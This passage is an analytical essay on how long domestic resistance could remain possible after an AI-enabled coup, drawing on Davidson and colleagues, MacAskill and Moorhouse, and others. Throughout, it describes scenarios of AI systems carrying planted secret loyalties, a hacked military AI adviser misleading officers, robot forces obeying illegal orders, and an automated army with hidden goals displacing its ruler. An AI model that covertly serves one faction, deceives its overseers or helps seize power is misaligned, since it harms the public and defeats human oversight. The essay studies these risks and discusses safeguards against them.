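# How long resistance could remain possible after an AI-enabled seizure of power

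## What does it mean for a takeover to become irreversible?

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI instead of many human supporters. The idea comes from researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies should control AI, and from longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. They fear that such a coup could happen, and that the same AI could then make the new rule impossible to undo.

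Three terms help separate the parts of that fear. Seizure is the event or process by which the group gains control of the state. Consolidation is the period afterwards, when the new rulers remove the remaining ways of unseating them. The resistance window is the time between seizure and the point at which people inside the country can no longer reverse it. The window can be open even when resistance is unlikely to succeed. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Tom Davidson discussed the Chinese Communist Party as a group that finished its seizure in the late 1940s and has still not finished consolidating. Davidson thinks many Chinese soldiers would disobey the party if it did something truly terrible, and the party works hard to keep workers content. On that reading, the window has been open for more than seventy years, though few people would expect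 anyone to use it.

### Soldiers, heads of government and companies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) uses the word "coup" for cases in which military or other elites take power by force or the threat of force. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The familiar form is the military coup, in which officers, usually senior ones, turn part of the army against the government. This happens abruptly, normally on an identifiable date.

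Backsliding is slower. A head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their own power, which in extreme cases ends in an executive coup, also called a self-coup. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state gains sole access to a huge AI workforce and uses it to win landslide elections. He then prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, and finally dissolves the legislature when nobody is left to stop him.

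A company could also seize power. In this scenario, a firm automates its own research, then its factories, and builds a large industrial base of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of small drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Davidson later called this a "corporate coup" in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, and conceded that it is the most speculative of the three scenarios. The nearest precedents are the "banana republic" cases, in which rich American firms arranged coups in poor countries but still needed soldiers from outside the company.

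The types can overlap. A president might weaken the courts for years, use the resulting freedom to automate the army carelessly, and then carry out what is in effect a military coup.

### Why rulers need other people

Nobody can govern a country alone. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who cannot personally collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns. Davidson and colleagues observe that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the administration and a workforce to produce economic output, and that depending on these people gives them some power. They can practise noncooperation by refusing to work, obey or enforce orders, or by obeying so slowly that the orders have no effect.

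In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. A few refusals at the top make an order harder to carry out, but they may not stop it if someone further down is willing to obey.

Soldiers have a stronger veto, and sometimes the expectation that they will disobey is enough. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that the plotters of the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey. Wiblin concludes more generally that a ruler who does not know whether the army will fire on a crowd has to act as though it might not.

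Resistance by the wider population takes longer and can continue after a coup has succeeded. Davidson cites a case in Ghana in which officers took power but governed badly and faced discontent across much of society. Unable to make people cooperate, they eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. Davidson expects something similar if plotters in the United States automated only the army. The public would regard the new government as illegitimate, and the country would "grind to a halt". This is conjecture, since the United States has never had a successful coup, but refusing to cooperate is an old form of resistance.

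AI matters here because it might replace the people who can refuse to cooperate. An AI system has what Davidson and colleagues call "singular loyalty" if it puts obedience to one person or small group above the law. With enough such systems, a ruler could do without reluctant soldiers and striking workers, and eventually without the allies who had helped in the coup.

Whether machines would be more obedient depends on how their makers train them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. According to a passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. So automation does not have to eliminate refusal. The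 danger that Davidson and colleagues describe arises when a leader has the authority or technical access to have machines built without it.

### What soldiers expect of other soldiers

If so many people can refuse, it is puzzling that coups ever succeed, sometimes with tiny forces. Davidson and colleagues cite figures of sixty troops for the coup that deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers for the Ghanaian coup of 1981.

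In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups are coordination games, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He tested the received wisdom about coups against 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. That received wisdom, as Sutton (2016) put it in a review, is that dissatisfied military leaders use their hard power to throw out their political masters. Singh rejects both the view that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, and the view that it is a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side.

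Suppose every officer dislikes the government but expects the others to defend it. An officer who rebels alone can expect arrest, so nobody rebels, and the expectation proves correct. If each officer instead expects the others to join a coup, resisting it alone is dangerous, so everybody goes along, and that expectation proves correct too. Both situations are stable, even though the officers' opinions of the government are the same in each.

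The plotters must quickly convince everyone that they have already won. They capture the broadcasting station to announce their victory, and occupy the parliament because everybody recognises it, even though it has no tactical value. Sometimes they gather the senior commanders, declare that all present have agreed, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, the commanders take the silence as further evidence of agreement. Davidson uses this account to explain how a tenth of an army could beat the rest, because even if most soldiers prefer the old government, they cannot safely find out whether others agree.

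Orbach accepts the core of Singh's theory but disputes how widely it applies. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and Orbach thinks older coups show that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. In the plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived, so assurances that the whole army had joined lost credibility once people learned he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, the rebels' prospects collapsed when the emperor ordered the army to put them down. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Singh's book in which mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. These objections are fair, but the German and Japanese cases can also be read as showing what makes an expectation believable.

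The failed Turkish coup of 2016 is harder to interpret. Orbach says the rebels did what Singh would have advised, taking a television station and broadcasting from it, but still lost as crowds surrounded their tanks. Singh, interviewed for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, called the coup a textbook failure. The plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, and they left another channel on the air long enough for President Erdoğan to use it.

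While human soldiers hold the weapons, a seizure of power that depends on what they expect one another to do could still be reversed if those expectations change. Expectations can also close the window for resistance early, because if everyone comes to believe that resistance is hopeless, few will try it, even when a general strike or a mutiny would still have worked.

### Three end points

Writers who call a takeover irreversible do not always mean the same thing. In the narrowest sense, a takeover becomes irreversible, and the resistance window ends, when domestic resistance can no longer unseat the rulers, whether through a strike, a mutiny, an election or a rival faction.

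A stronger claim is that outside states can no longer reverse the outcome either. Davidson and colleagues note in a footnote that plotters who control a single state might still face foreign powers able to stop them from entrenching themselves permanently, unless treaties of non-interference prevented those powers from acting. How much protection this offers depends on the country. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that the dictator of a weaker state might have to strike a deal with a country like the United States to stay in power. A group that had seized the United States itself, with its lead in AI, might go on to dominate everyone who could have intervened, which Davidson treats as a further stage after control of the country.

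The strongest claim is that the rule persists indefinitely. Researchers call this lock-in, meaning that rulers, institutions or values last for a very long time and resist all attempts at change. This claim does not follow from the other two. Davidson describes a scenario that shows this, though it was not intended as an example. A president stages a coup with an automated army that seems loyal but secretly has goals of its own, and the army later pushes the president aside. The president's rule ends even though citizens lost their chance to resist long before.

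A prediction that rule would last "indefinitely" therefore doesn't estimate how long resistance could remain possible. It describes only the period after the takeover becomes irreversible, which could follow a struggle of a week or of thirty years.

### Where the clock starts

The start of a takeover can be as hard to date as the point at which it becomes irreversible. Suppose a president illegally orders the army to buy only robots that obey the president personally. Three years later, on a Monday, with most units converted, the president goes on television and dissolves the legislature. That Friday, the last human brigades give up their weapons to the machines, and after that nobody in the country can undo the takeover. The period in which resistance was possible lasted four days if the takeover began when the legislature was dissolved, and about three years if it began with the order.

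People had three years to resist if we count from the first illegal act, four days if we count from the public declaration, and no time at all if we count from the automation of the army, because resistance became impossible at that point. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact of this case and still publish estimates that differ by a factor of more than 250. The case also assumes that an automated army is enough to end resistance. If the president still needed human workers to run the power stations, resistance would remain possible for longer, whichever starting point we used.

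In real takeovers, it can be less clear when the old legal order ends. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before Hugo Chávez won office and which most observers considered an authoritarian state by 2020. The old legal order ended sometime in between, but Davidson does not claim to know exactly when.

AI could make the start of a takeover even harder to identify. Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties, hidden instructions that make an AI system serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. Someone inside an AI company could plant them years before any army adopted the systems. The decisive act would then come long before anyone else knew there was something to resist. Davidson and colleagues also mention, but set aside, the possibility that a company grows faster than the rest of the economy until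 it has lawfully bought control of most of the country's resources. No illegal act would mark the start of that takeover. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, argues that gradual processes such as rising inequality and the public's declining understanding of events could be as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power.

The most workable starting point for comparing cases is the moment the group gains control of the state. That is usually close to the declaration in a military coup, and when the last effective check fails in an executive coup. Starting there makes slow takeovers look quick, because it leaves out the years in which courts, voters and officials could have acted. An estimate for an executive coup therefore means little without a second figure for how long the erosion of checks lasted beforehand.

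### Capability dates and coup probabilities

The same writings discuss two other quantities, neither of which measures time after a seizure. One is the date at which AI becomes capable enough to make such a coup possible, which is when the danger might begin. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that many researchers and industry leaders found it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. Even if that date came early, resistance could remain possible for a long time after a seizure if armies adopted the technology slowly or robots remained scarce.

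The other is the probability that somebody attempts a coup and succeeds. When AXRP asked about the United States, Davidson gave a figure of 10% and called it "very made up". Davidson reached it by imagining a couple of necessary steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40%. Two such steps give 16%, and Davidson wondered whether the total should be higher, since a president and a company are separate routes to a coup. The calculation doesn't include how long a coup would stay reversible, so the same 10% could describe a coup that citizens had a decade to undo or one that became final the same day.

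The quantities may still influence one another. Very fast AI progress could bring the date forward and also speed up the replacement of soldiers and workers. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came their way. If so, plotters who expect the window to be short could be more likely to make an attempt, since they would have less to fear from the people they had overthrown.

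## What have researchers said about how long the window lasts?

Researchers who worry about AI-enabled coups have written a good deal about how one could happen and how long the resulting regime might last, but much less about the time in between, when people could still undo it. The best-known works describe what would have to change before resistance became useless, and argue that the regime could survive for an extremely long time. They don't estimate how long resistance would remain possible.

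Many of these works contain dates and numbers, which readers can easily mistake for estimates of how long the window lasts. A stated duration would be a claim such as "people would have two years after the coup". An implied duration is one that a reader has to work out from the author's other claims. An illustration is a date or sequence of events meant to make a story concrete, not to forecast.

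### Scenarios that end on the day of the coup

Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. In their account of the aftermath, AI workers first replace people who strike or disobey, and later replace the coup leader's own allies. The leader could then stay in power "indefinitely" by having AI systems pursue the same goals far into the future.

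This order implies that some time passes between the coup and the end of resistance, because the new rulers still have people to replace. How much time depends on when the coup happens. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to spread gradually, although they think the mere ability to automate everyone could make a coup possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a country needs ten years to automate all its essential work. Rulers who seize power in the third year might depend on human workers for another seven, and rulers who seize it in the ninth might depend on them for one, though they might speed the process up after taking power. A single number therefore couldn't cover all the coups that Davidson and colleagues have in mind.

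The longest of their scenarios ends with the seizure of power, so it gives no timetable for resistance afterwards. It takes place in 2030, when the US government launches "Project Prometheus" to bring all frontier AI development under one authority. The project's fictional head, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later generation, and the military unknowingly adopts drones, tanks and communication networks that share it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

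The other scenarios stop at about the same point. In one, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools hacks the army's robots, disables some of them, uses the rest to impose martial law and disbands the legislature. In another, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The officers then set up an interim government without serious opposition. The scenario in which the company builds its own drone army goes slightly further, since the drones patrol the capital and put down resistance, but it doesn't cover the rest of the country.

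The year 2030 is only when an imaginary project begins, so it can't be used to estimate when resistance would end. The scenarios stop before showing whether the workers at the power stations turn up the next morning, or whether the generals who could not countermand Reeves's robots find a way to switch them off a month later. Davidson and colleagues wrote the scenarios to show how somebody could take power and had no need to continue them, so it would be unfair to treat the omission as a prediction that resistance would collapse at once.

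### What would have to happen before the window closed

Davidson has talked more about the aftermath in interviews. In April 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that most of this research had concerned the seizure of power, and described consolidation as a "next stage". Rob Wiblin had asked about the Chinese Communist Party, which already rules and might use AI to make its rule permanent. Davidson answered that a leader could use obedient AI to automate the military first and the rest of the economy later, until the leader no longer had to satisfy anyone else's interests.

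Wiblin pointed out that this would also threaten the generals and the thousand or so most senior people in the party, who would lose their own power and so have a reason to block it while they still could. Davidson agreed, and for that reason favours making it widely known whom a country's AI systems obey. On this view, the length of the window depends partly on whether insiders notice what is happening before the leader can do without them, so it could close early for reasons largely unrelated to the number of robots.

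Davidson expects that a coup in the United States would bring the country to a halt if the plotters had automated only the army. They could avoid this with an army of machines willing to fire on protesters and enough AI systems and robots to do the work of people who refuse. Davidson also imagines a million drones following individuals around to make sure they did their jobs, which would let the rulers force people to work instead of replacing them.

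This reasoning supports very different durations. If the replacement workforce already exists at the time of the coup, the window could be extremely short. It could be longer if the plotters have only designs, because they would have to build the workforce while depending on miners, electricians and port workers who may want them gone. Davidson didn't say in that exchange which case was more likely. The statement is best read as a condition (people keep their leverage until somebody can replace or coerce them). To get a duration from it, somebody has to estimate how long replacement or coercion would take.

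There is some reason to think a seizure could come well before that point. In the same interview, Davidson guessed that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough to capture the key targets and intimidate the key people. The million drones Davidson imagined being used to watch workers are a hundred times as many, but still only one for roughly every 340 Americans. Neither figure is a forecast. But if taking a capital requires far fewer machines than governing a hostile population, an impatient group could take power years before it could hold it without the population's consent.

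Davidson made a similar point to AXRP in August 2025. A plotter might need secret loyalty from only 10% of the military's AI systems, as long as the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. That could be enough on the first day, but it is less clear what the other 90% would do a month later if the courts had ruled the takeover illegal. Davidson also expects an automated military to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and isn't sure that one group could secretly gain control of them all. Davidson raised this as an obstacle to a coup by a company, but it would also slow down a ruler who had taken power with part of the army and wanted the rest.

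The AXRP interview also contains Davidson's fullest description of consolidation. The host, Daniel Filan, asked what a president would do with a loyal robot army, and suggested that the drones might shoot police officers who got in the way. Davidson thought the president would use as little force as possible, because it would still be useful for people to see the government as legitimate. In his scenario, the president would ignore the courts and the legislature a little more each time. If protesters gathered, drones would send them home. AI would replace officials who didn't do as they were told, and anyone who openly refused might lose their job and go to prison. As this continued, everyone would realize that nobody could stop the president.

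Davidson gives no dates, and the account can be read in two ways. The window may have closed when the president gained control of the robots, in which case the rest of the story is only about the public finding out. Or it may have stayed open for as long as the president still relied on human officials, because enough of them could have refused together before AI replaced them. The answer depends on whether armed force alone can keep a government running. Davidson's remark about the country grinding to a halt suggests that it can't, which favours the second reading, at least while the economy still runs on human labour.

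### How long is "a very long time"?

These researchers are more confident about what happens once the window has closed. When Filan asked how AI-enabled coups compared with other dangers from AI, Davidson ranked them second in importance, behind a takeover by AI itself and ahead of biological attacks by terrorists using AI, partly because of how long their effects could last. Davidson thinks it would be hard for a biological weapon to kill everyone, whereas people who seized power with AI could "just hang onto control", and it is easy to imagine them doing so for a very long time.

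This claim about duration affects how much attention the whole problem deserves, so its basis matters. Davidson said that the comparison had not received much thought, and the claim is that a certain story is easy to tell. That is a reasonable basis for taking a risk seriously, but a poor one for judging how many regimes would become permanent. Davidson was also less sure about weaker countries, and left open whether a new dictator there would keep power long enough to make it permanent.

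In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, because the amount of thinking that AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount that humans do. They worry about who might exploit this, including existing dictators, elected leaders, foreign hackers and companies that build a country's automated forces. They expect a loyal army and police force of drones and robots to be able to suppress uprisings, while surveillance and lie detection help the regime find its opponents.

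MacAskill and Moorhouse also explain why such a regime might not decay. Human supporters change their minds, retire and die, so a ruler has to keep winning loyalty from new people. A regime with a perfectly loyal AI system could save a copy and keep replacing its workforce with fresh versions of it. The researchers conclude that regimes could "entrench themselves, and then last an extremely long time". The entrenchment would have to happen within the resistance window, but they don't estimate how long it would take.

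MacAskill and Moorhouse define a "grand challenge" as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. They say that a stable world dictatorship would qualify even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. They are concerned with how probable a reversal is, so it makes little difference to their argument whether one ever becomes strictly impossible.

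An estimate of when the window closes has to say how small the chance of a reversal must be before the window counts as closed. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has roughly even odds of surviving for 69 years. If its leaders reduce the annual chance to one in 10,000, it has the same odds of surviving for about 6,900 years. Most people would then call the regime irreversible in practice, but there might be no particular year in which it became so.

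MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect a shorter window for resistance than past rulers faced. They imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, while people still think and negotiate at their normal speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They also compare this to technology advancing at its normal pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

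If AI sped up technical progress, a ruler might get the tools of control much sooner, while opponents would still need the usual number of months to build trust and organise a general strike. If ten years of technical work took one year, the opposition would have one year to do its own work instead of ten. But a ruler couldn't speed everything up. Factories take time to build, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress wherever researchers need long or expensive experiments. Their estimates of how fast robots and factories could multiply are also relevant to how long rulers would need human workers. Opponents might have AI too, unless the rulers kept the best systems to themselves. Faster technical progress would therefore plausibly shorten the window for resistance, but the argument doesn't establish by how much.

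In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson cited an observation by Carl Shulman, a researcher he credits with having discussed AI power grabs for several years. Shulman noted that Britain and its empire grew from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States already produces about 25%. If its lead in AI gave it a similar relative gain, it would produce a large majority of the world's output.

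The comparison must concern the ratio of one country's output to the rest of the world's, since an eightfold increase in a 25% share would give 200%. Britain's ratio rose from about 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of about 8.6. Applying that factor to the American ratio of 25:75 gives a share of about 74%. That fits Davidson's conclusion, but Davidson used the comparison to suggest how far one country could pull ahead. Britain's rise took four centuries, and we can't infer from it how quickly this would happen with AI. The comparison also concerns resistance from abroad rather than from the country's own citizens.

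### Numbers that measure something else

Some of the most quotable numbers in this literature concern the time before a coup. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He uses this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to illustrate powerful AI. He lists five dangers, one of which is that a dictator or a rogue company might control the country and use it to gain decisive power over the whole world.

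Amodei thinks AI of this kind could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. Like the capability dates mentioned earlier, this forecast is about when the danger might begin.

Two of Amodei's other remarks bear on the window. Amodei writes that such systems would be fast enough to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, although the physical world might slow them down. In reply to the objection that AI has no body, Amodei says that it could take control of existing robots, including self-driving cars, or build new ones. Amodei also suspects that AI might not need a physical presence at all, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. This point is about AI that acts for itself, but it would also apply to a human ruler with AI helpers. A ruler who relied on people to carry out instructions could perhaps take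 control quickly, but those people could still stop, so a fast seizure without robots might leave a long window for resistance.

Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. That automation could happen long before anybody attempted a coup. The estimate matters to the window only indirectly, because better software might help a ruler find dissidents or design robots but would not by itself put robots in the power stations.

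Other estimates concern how long it would take to seize power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company with a huge industrial base might need only a few months to switch its factories to weapons and seize power. He thought an American president who wanted to remove constitutional limits by legal means would need a long time, partly because senators serve six-year terms. These estimates cover only the period before a seizure, so they don't show which ruler would be easier to remove afterwards.

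*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared the month after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model the company then considered too dangerous to release publicly. The post concerns a small group, inside or outside an AI company, that uses such a model to disrupt important computer systems at a decisive moment. The group would need fewer accomplices because the model can find and exploit weaknesses by itself.

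Anthropic gave Apple, Google, JP Morgan Chase and other organisations early access so that they could repair their systems first. The post describes this as narrowing the window for disruption, meaning the period in which attackers are ahead of defenders. Anthropic warned that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Those timescales are for preventing an attack and don't depend on whether anyone seizes power. More relevantly, one reader commented that lock-in would require less advanced AI than superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If so, the tools for consolidating power could arrive earlier than expected by people who associate permanent rule with superintelligence.

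A commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement of the report by Davidson and colleagues reasoned that AI must already be very capable by the time it can support a coup. The commenter concluded that a country with a big lead would probably "soon" be able to end the international AI race too, though this wouldn't follow if the race were close. "Soon" could mean weeks or years, and the comment concerns rival countries. It is still useful because it identifies the size of the lead as a factor that an estimate would have to include.

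### Why these authors may have left the number out

Most of the evidence described so far is argument. Researchers identify something that limits rulers today, such as the need for willing soldiers, and explain how AI could remove it. Such an argument can be sound without data, and it supports the conclusion that the window would be shorter than it would have been for the same ruler without AI. But it doesn't establish whether a ten-year window would shrink to eight years or to a week. The interviews add the judgement of Davidson, who has thought about the subject for longer than most people, but he gave those answers in conversation. Fiction, including a scenario that 80,000 Hours has published about a gradual takeover, can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but the writer chooses the dates.

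Davidson and colleagues do estimate other quantities, such as how many AI workers one company could run by 2030. They divide an estimate of the largest company's projected computing power, about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second, by estimates of what a human brain does, which range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. The result is between one million and ten billion workers, each doing about as much thinking as a person.

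Even for that fairly well-defined problem, the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. To estimate the resistance window, they would also have to know how many human jobs a country can't do without, how quickly the rulers could fill them with machines, how many people would refuse to work and how long a government could survive their refusal. The last two depend on how people would behave under a kind of government that has never existed. The authors may understandably have thought that a number would look more precise than their knowledge allowed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson declined even to give a probability for a small group seizing the United States. He said that any number would be made up, and would say only that the probability couldn't confidently be put below 1%.

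Their practical aims may be another reason, since people who want companies and governments to adopt safeguards have little reason to dwell on the months after those safeguards fail. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that would work before a coup, such as training AI systems to follow the law, buying military AI from more than one supplier and making sure that no single person commands enough of it to take over. These precautions make sense whether the window would last a week or a decade. Davidson also told AXRP that it is often better to talk about "system integrity" and the rule of law than about coups, which can sound extreme and accusatory.

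The length of the window affects whether a dictatorship ever becomes secure, so it should matter a great deal even to longtermists, who might see a delay of one year or ten as trivial if the dictatorship could then last for thousands of years. Suppose that resistance has a 10% chance of success in each year that the window stays open. A one-year window gives a 10% chance of removing the rulers, and a ten-year window gives about 65%. The annual figure is invented and would probably change over time.

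The length of the window would also affect what people should prepare for. If it is likely to last a few days, almost all the effort should go into prevention. If it is likely to last several years, it could be worth protecting what resistance would need, such as independent means of communication and unions able to organise a long strike.

### The published statements compared

| Source | Who takes or holds power | What it gives about time | Kind of statement |
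|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Heads of state, military officials or AI company leaders | AI replaces opponents and later allies; rule could then last "indefinitely" | Argument, with illustrations (one begins in 2030) |
| 80,000 Hours interview with Davidson | A tiny group, mainly in the United States | People keep their leverage until rulers can replace or coerce them | Implied condition without a length; interview judgement |
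| AXRP interview with Davidson | Mainly a president with a loyal robot army | Checks disappear step by step; control could last "a very long time" | Illustration and interview judgement |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Dictators, elected leaders, companies or hackers | Regimes entrench themselves, then last "an extremely long time" | Argument |
| Shulman, as Davidson cites him in 80,000 Hours | A country with a large lead in AI | Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in 400 years | Historical analogy about dominance abroad |
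| Amodei | A dictator or rogue company | Powerful AI may be one or two years away, or considerably further | Forecast of capability, not of time after seizure |
| *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* | A small group inside or outside an AI company | Attackers may be ahead until defenders repair their systems | Argument about the time before a coup |

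## How much would automated soldiers and police shorten resistance?

Mass protest has often worked because a ruler has to rely on soldiers or police who might refuse to shoot at the crowd. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, and that this "really does tie the hands" of people who have just carried out a coup. AI systems built to follow instructions, he said, "will just fire". If that is right, a ruler with enough of them has removed one of the main ways ordinary people can unseat a government.

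Expecting troops to refuse can be enough to stop a ruler from using force, as it was for the Soviet plotters of 1991. Suppose a ruler facing a huge crowd can negotiate a safe exit, worth 60 on a scale where staying in power is worth 100. If the ruler orders the troops to fire and they join the crowd instead, the ruler gets nothing. Giving the order makes sense only if the chance of obedience is above 60%. A ruler who puts it at 50% will negotiate, even though the troops might well have obeyed, while one who is 95% sure of a robot army will give the order. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the ruler's doubt matters more than how many soldiers would really mutiny.

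People are more willing to join a protest if they expect the army to hold back, much as the officers in Singh's account join whichever side they expect to win. A ruler whose machines reliably follow orders would therefore probably face smaller crowds from the start.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, gives a broader version of the argument. It describes two ways that security forces (the military, police and intelligence services) tie a government to its people. Whole organisations or individual members can refuse particular orders. The forces can also overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Automation weakens both ties because robots have no relatives among the people they are used against.

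Machines would also make repression less politically risky for the ruler. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons make it politically easier for a strong state to invade a weak one, because fewer of its own soldiers die. The paper is about wars between countries, but the same reasoning plausibly applies at home, since a ruler who lost drones instead of police in a riot would have no deaths on his own side to explain.

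### How often do people refuse?

How much automation would shorten resistance depends on how reliably human soldiers and police would refuse to fire on crowds, and some rulers can already find people who will fire. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the Iranian protests of January 2026 as the largest since 1979, with millions in the streets across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Foreign fighters have fewer ties to the crowd than local conscripts do, so they may give a ruler some of the obedience that robots would.

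Evidence about American troops is thin. *The duty to disobey (an order to conduct an unlawful nuclear strike)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2025 poll of about 800 troops in which 9% said they would obey any order. When asked what would make them disobey, 26% mentioned harming civilians unprompted, the most common reason given. Yet 69% said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. The poll is weak evidence because answering a survey question about bombing a distant city is very different from facing a crowd of one's neighbours with a rifle, but it suggests that reluctance depends a great deal on the particular order.

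The law doesn't always protect soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that US law denies soldiers the liberty to refuse some orders that violate basic limits on going to war, including the international ban on aggression. Those limits concern wars abroad, so the article doesn't show that soldiers would have to fire on protesters.

Automation would therefore make less difference in a state that already has people it trusts to kill on its orders than in a country like the United States, where Davidson thinks a plotter could hardly start discussing a coup with officers without raising the alarm. If the refusal argument is right, we should expect automation to shorten the resistance window most in places where it would otherwise have been longest.

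### What the machines would have to be like

The argument depends on machines that can do everything a soldier or police officer does. Davidson and colleagues explicitly assume AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots that "fully replace human soldiers", capabilities they say are far beyond what existed in April 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes only that AI automates much of the security forces' work and improves surveillance, and it draws a milder conclusion, that effective protest could become "increasingly difficult".

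The machines also have to be widespread. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about armies that have deployed autonomous systems throughout, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise describes a hypothetical army and police force made up entirely of drones and robots. A coup itself wouldn't need the entire military, but the tiny forces that seized power in Dahomey and Ghana succeeded because everyone else stood aside. Those coups provide little evidence about whether a partly automated army could hold down protests for the next two years while its human units remained armed in their barracks.

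The machines must also be loyal only to the ruler. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because they think there will be pressure to make military AI follow the law. In one of their scenarios, though, officials buy robots during a crisis and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

The ruler also has to know that the machines will obey. Davidson and colleagues think armies are more likely to buy AI that nobody trained for coups at all than AI trained to take part in one, so it might be unclear beforehand what the systems would do in a coup. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked listeners to assume that researchers had largely solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Without that assumption, a ruler might be as unsure of the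 robots as of the conscripts they replaced, and in the example above would still negotiate.

Finally, the machines have to keep working without human maintainers. Davidson and colleagues spell out this assumption least. They expect AI eventually to design and manufacture weapons without any human involvement, which would presumably include repairs. Until then, the technicians who maintain the machines could refuse orders in the soldiers' place. Suppose a ruler replaces 10,000 soldiers with 10,000 machines and 200 technicians. The ruler could watch, bribe or frighten 200 people more easily than 10,000, but losing any one of them would also do more damage.

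If one of these assumptions fails, the argument is weaker but still partly holds. A half-automated army, for example, might still deter many protests. But the claim that machines would completely close the route soon after a seizure requires every assumption to hold.

### Taking a capital and policing a country

The number of machines a ruler needs depends on what the machines are for. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson guessed that "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones" would be enough for the first few days of a coup. The drones would only have to deter the US military from intervening, not defeat it, and they would have help from AI that was good at building alliances and making the group seizing power look stronger than it was.

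Policing takes far larger forces. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, a US Army journal article, Quinlivan (1995) compared the security forces that governments had used to keep or restore order in different places. He argued that the size of the force needed depends on the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the work is protecting and controlling ordinary people where they live.

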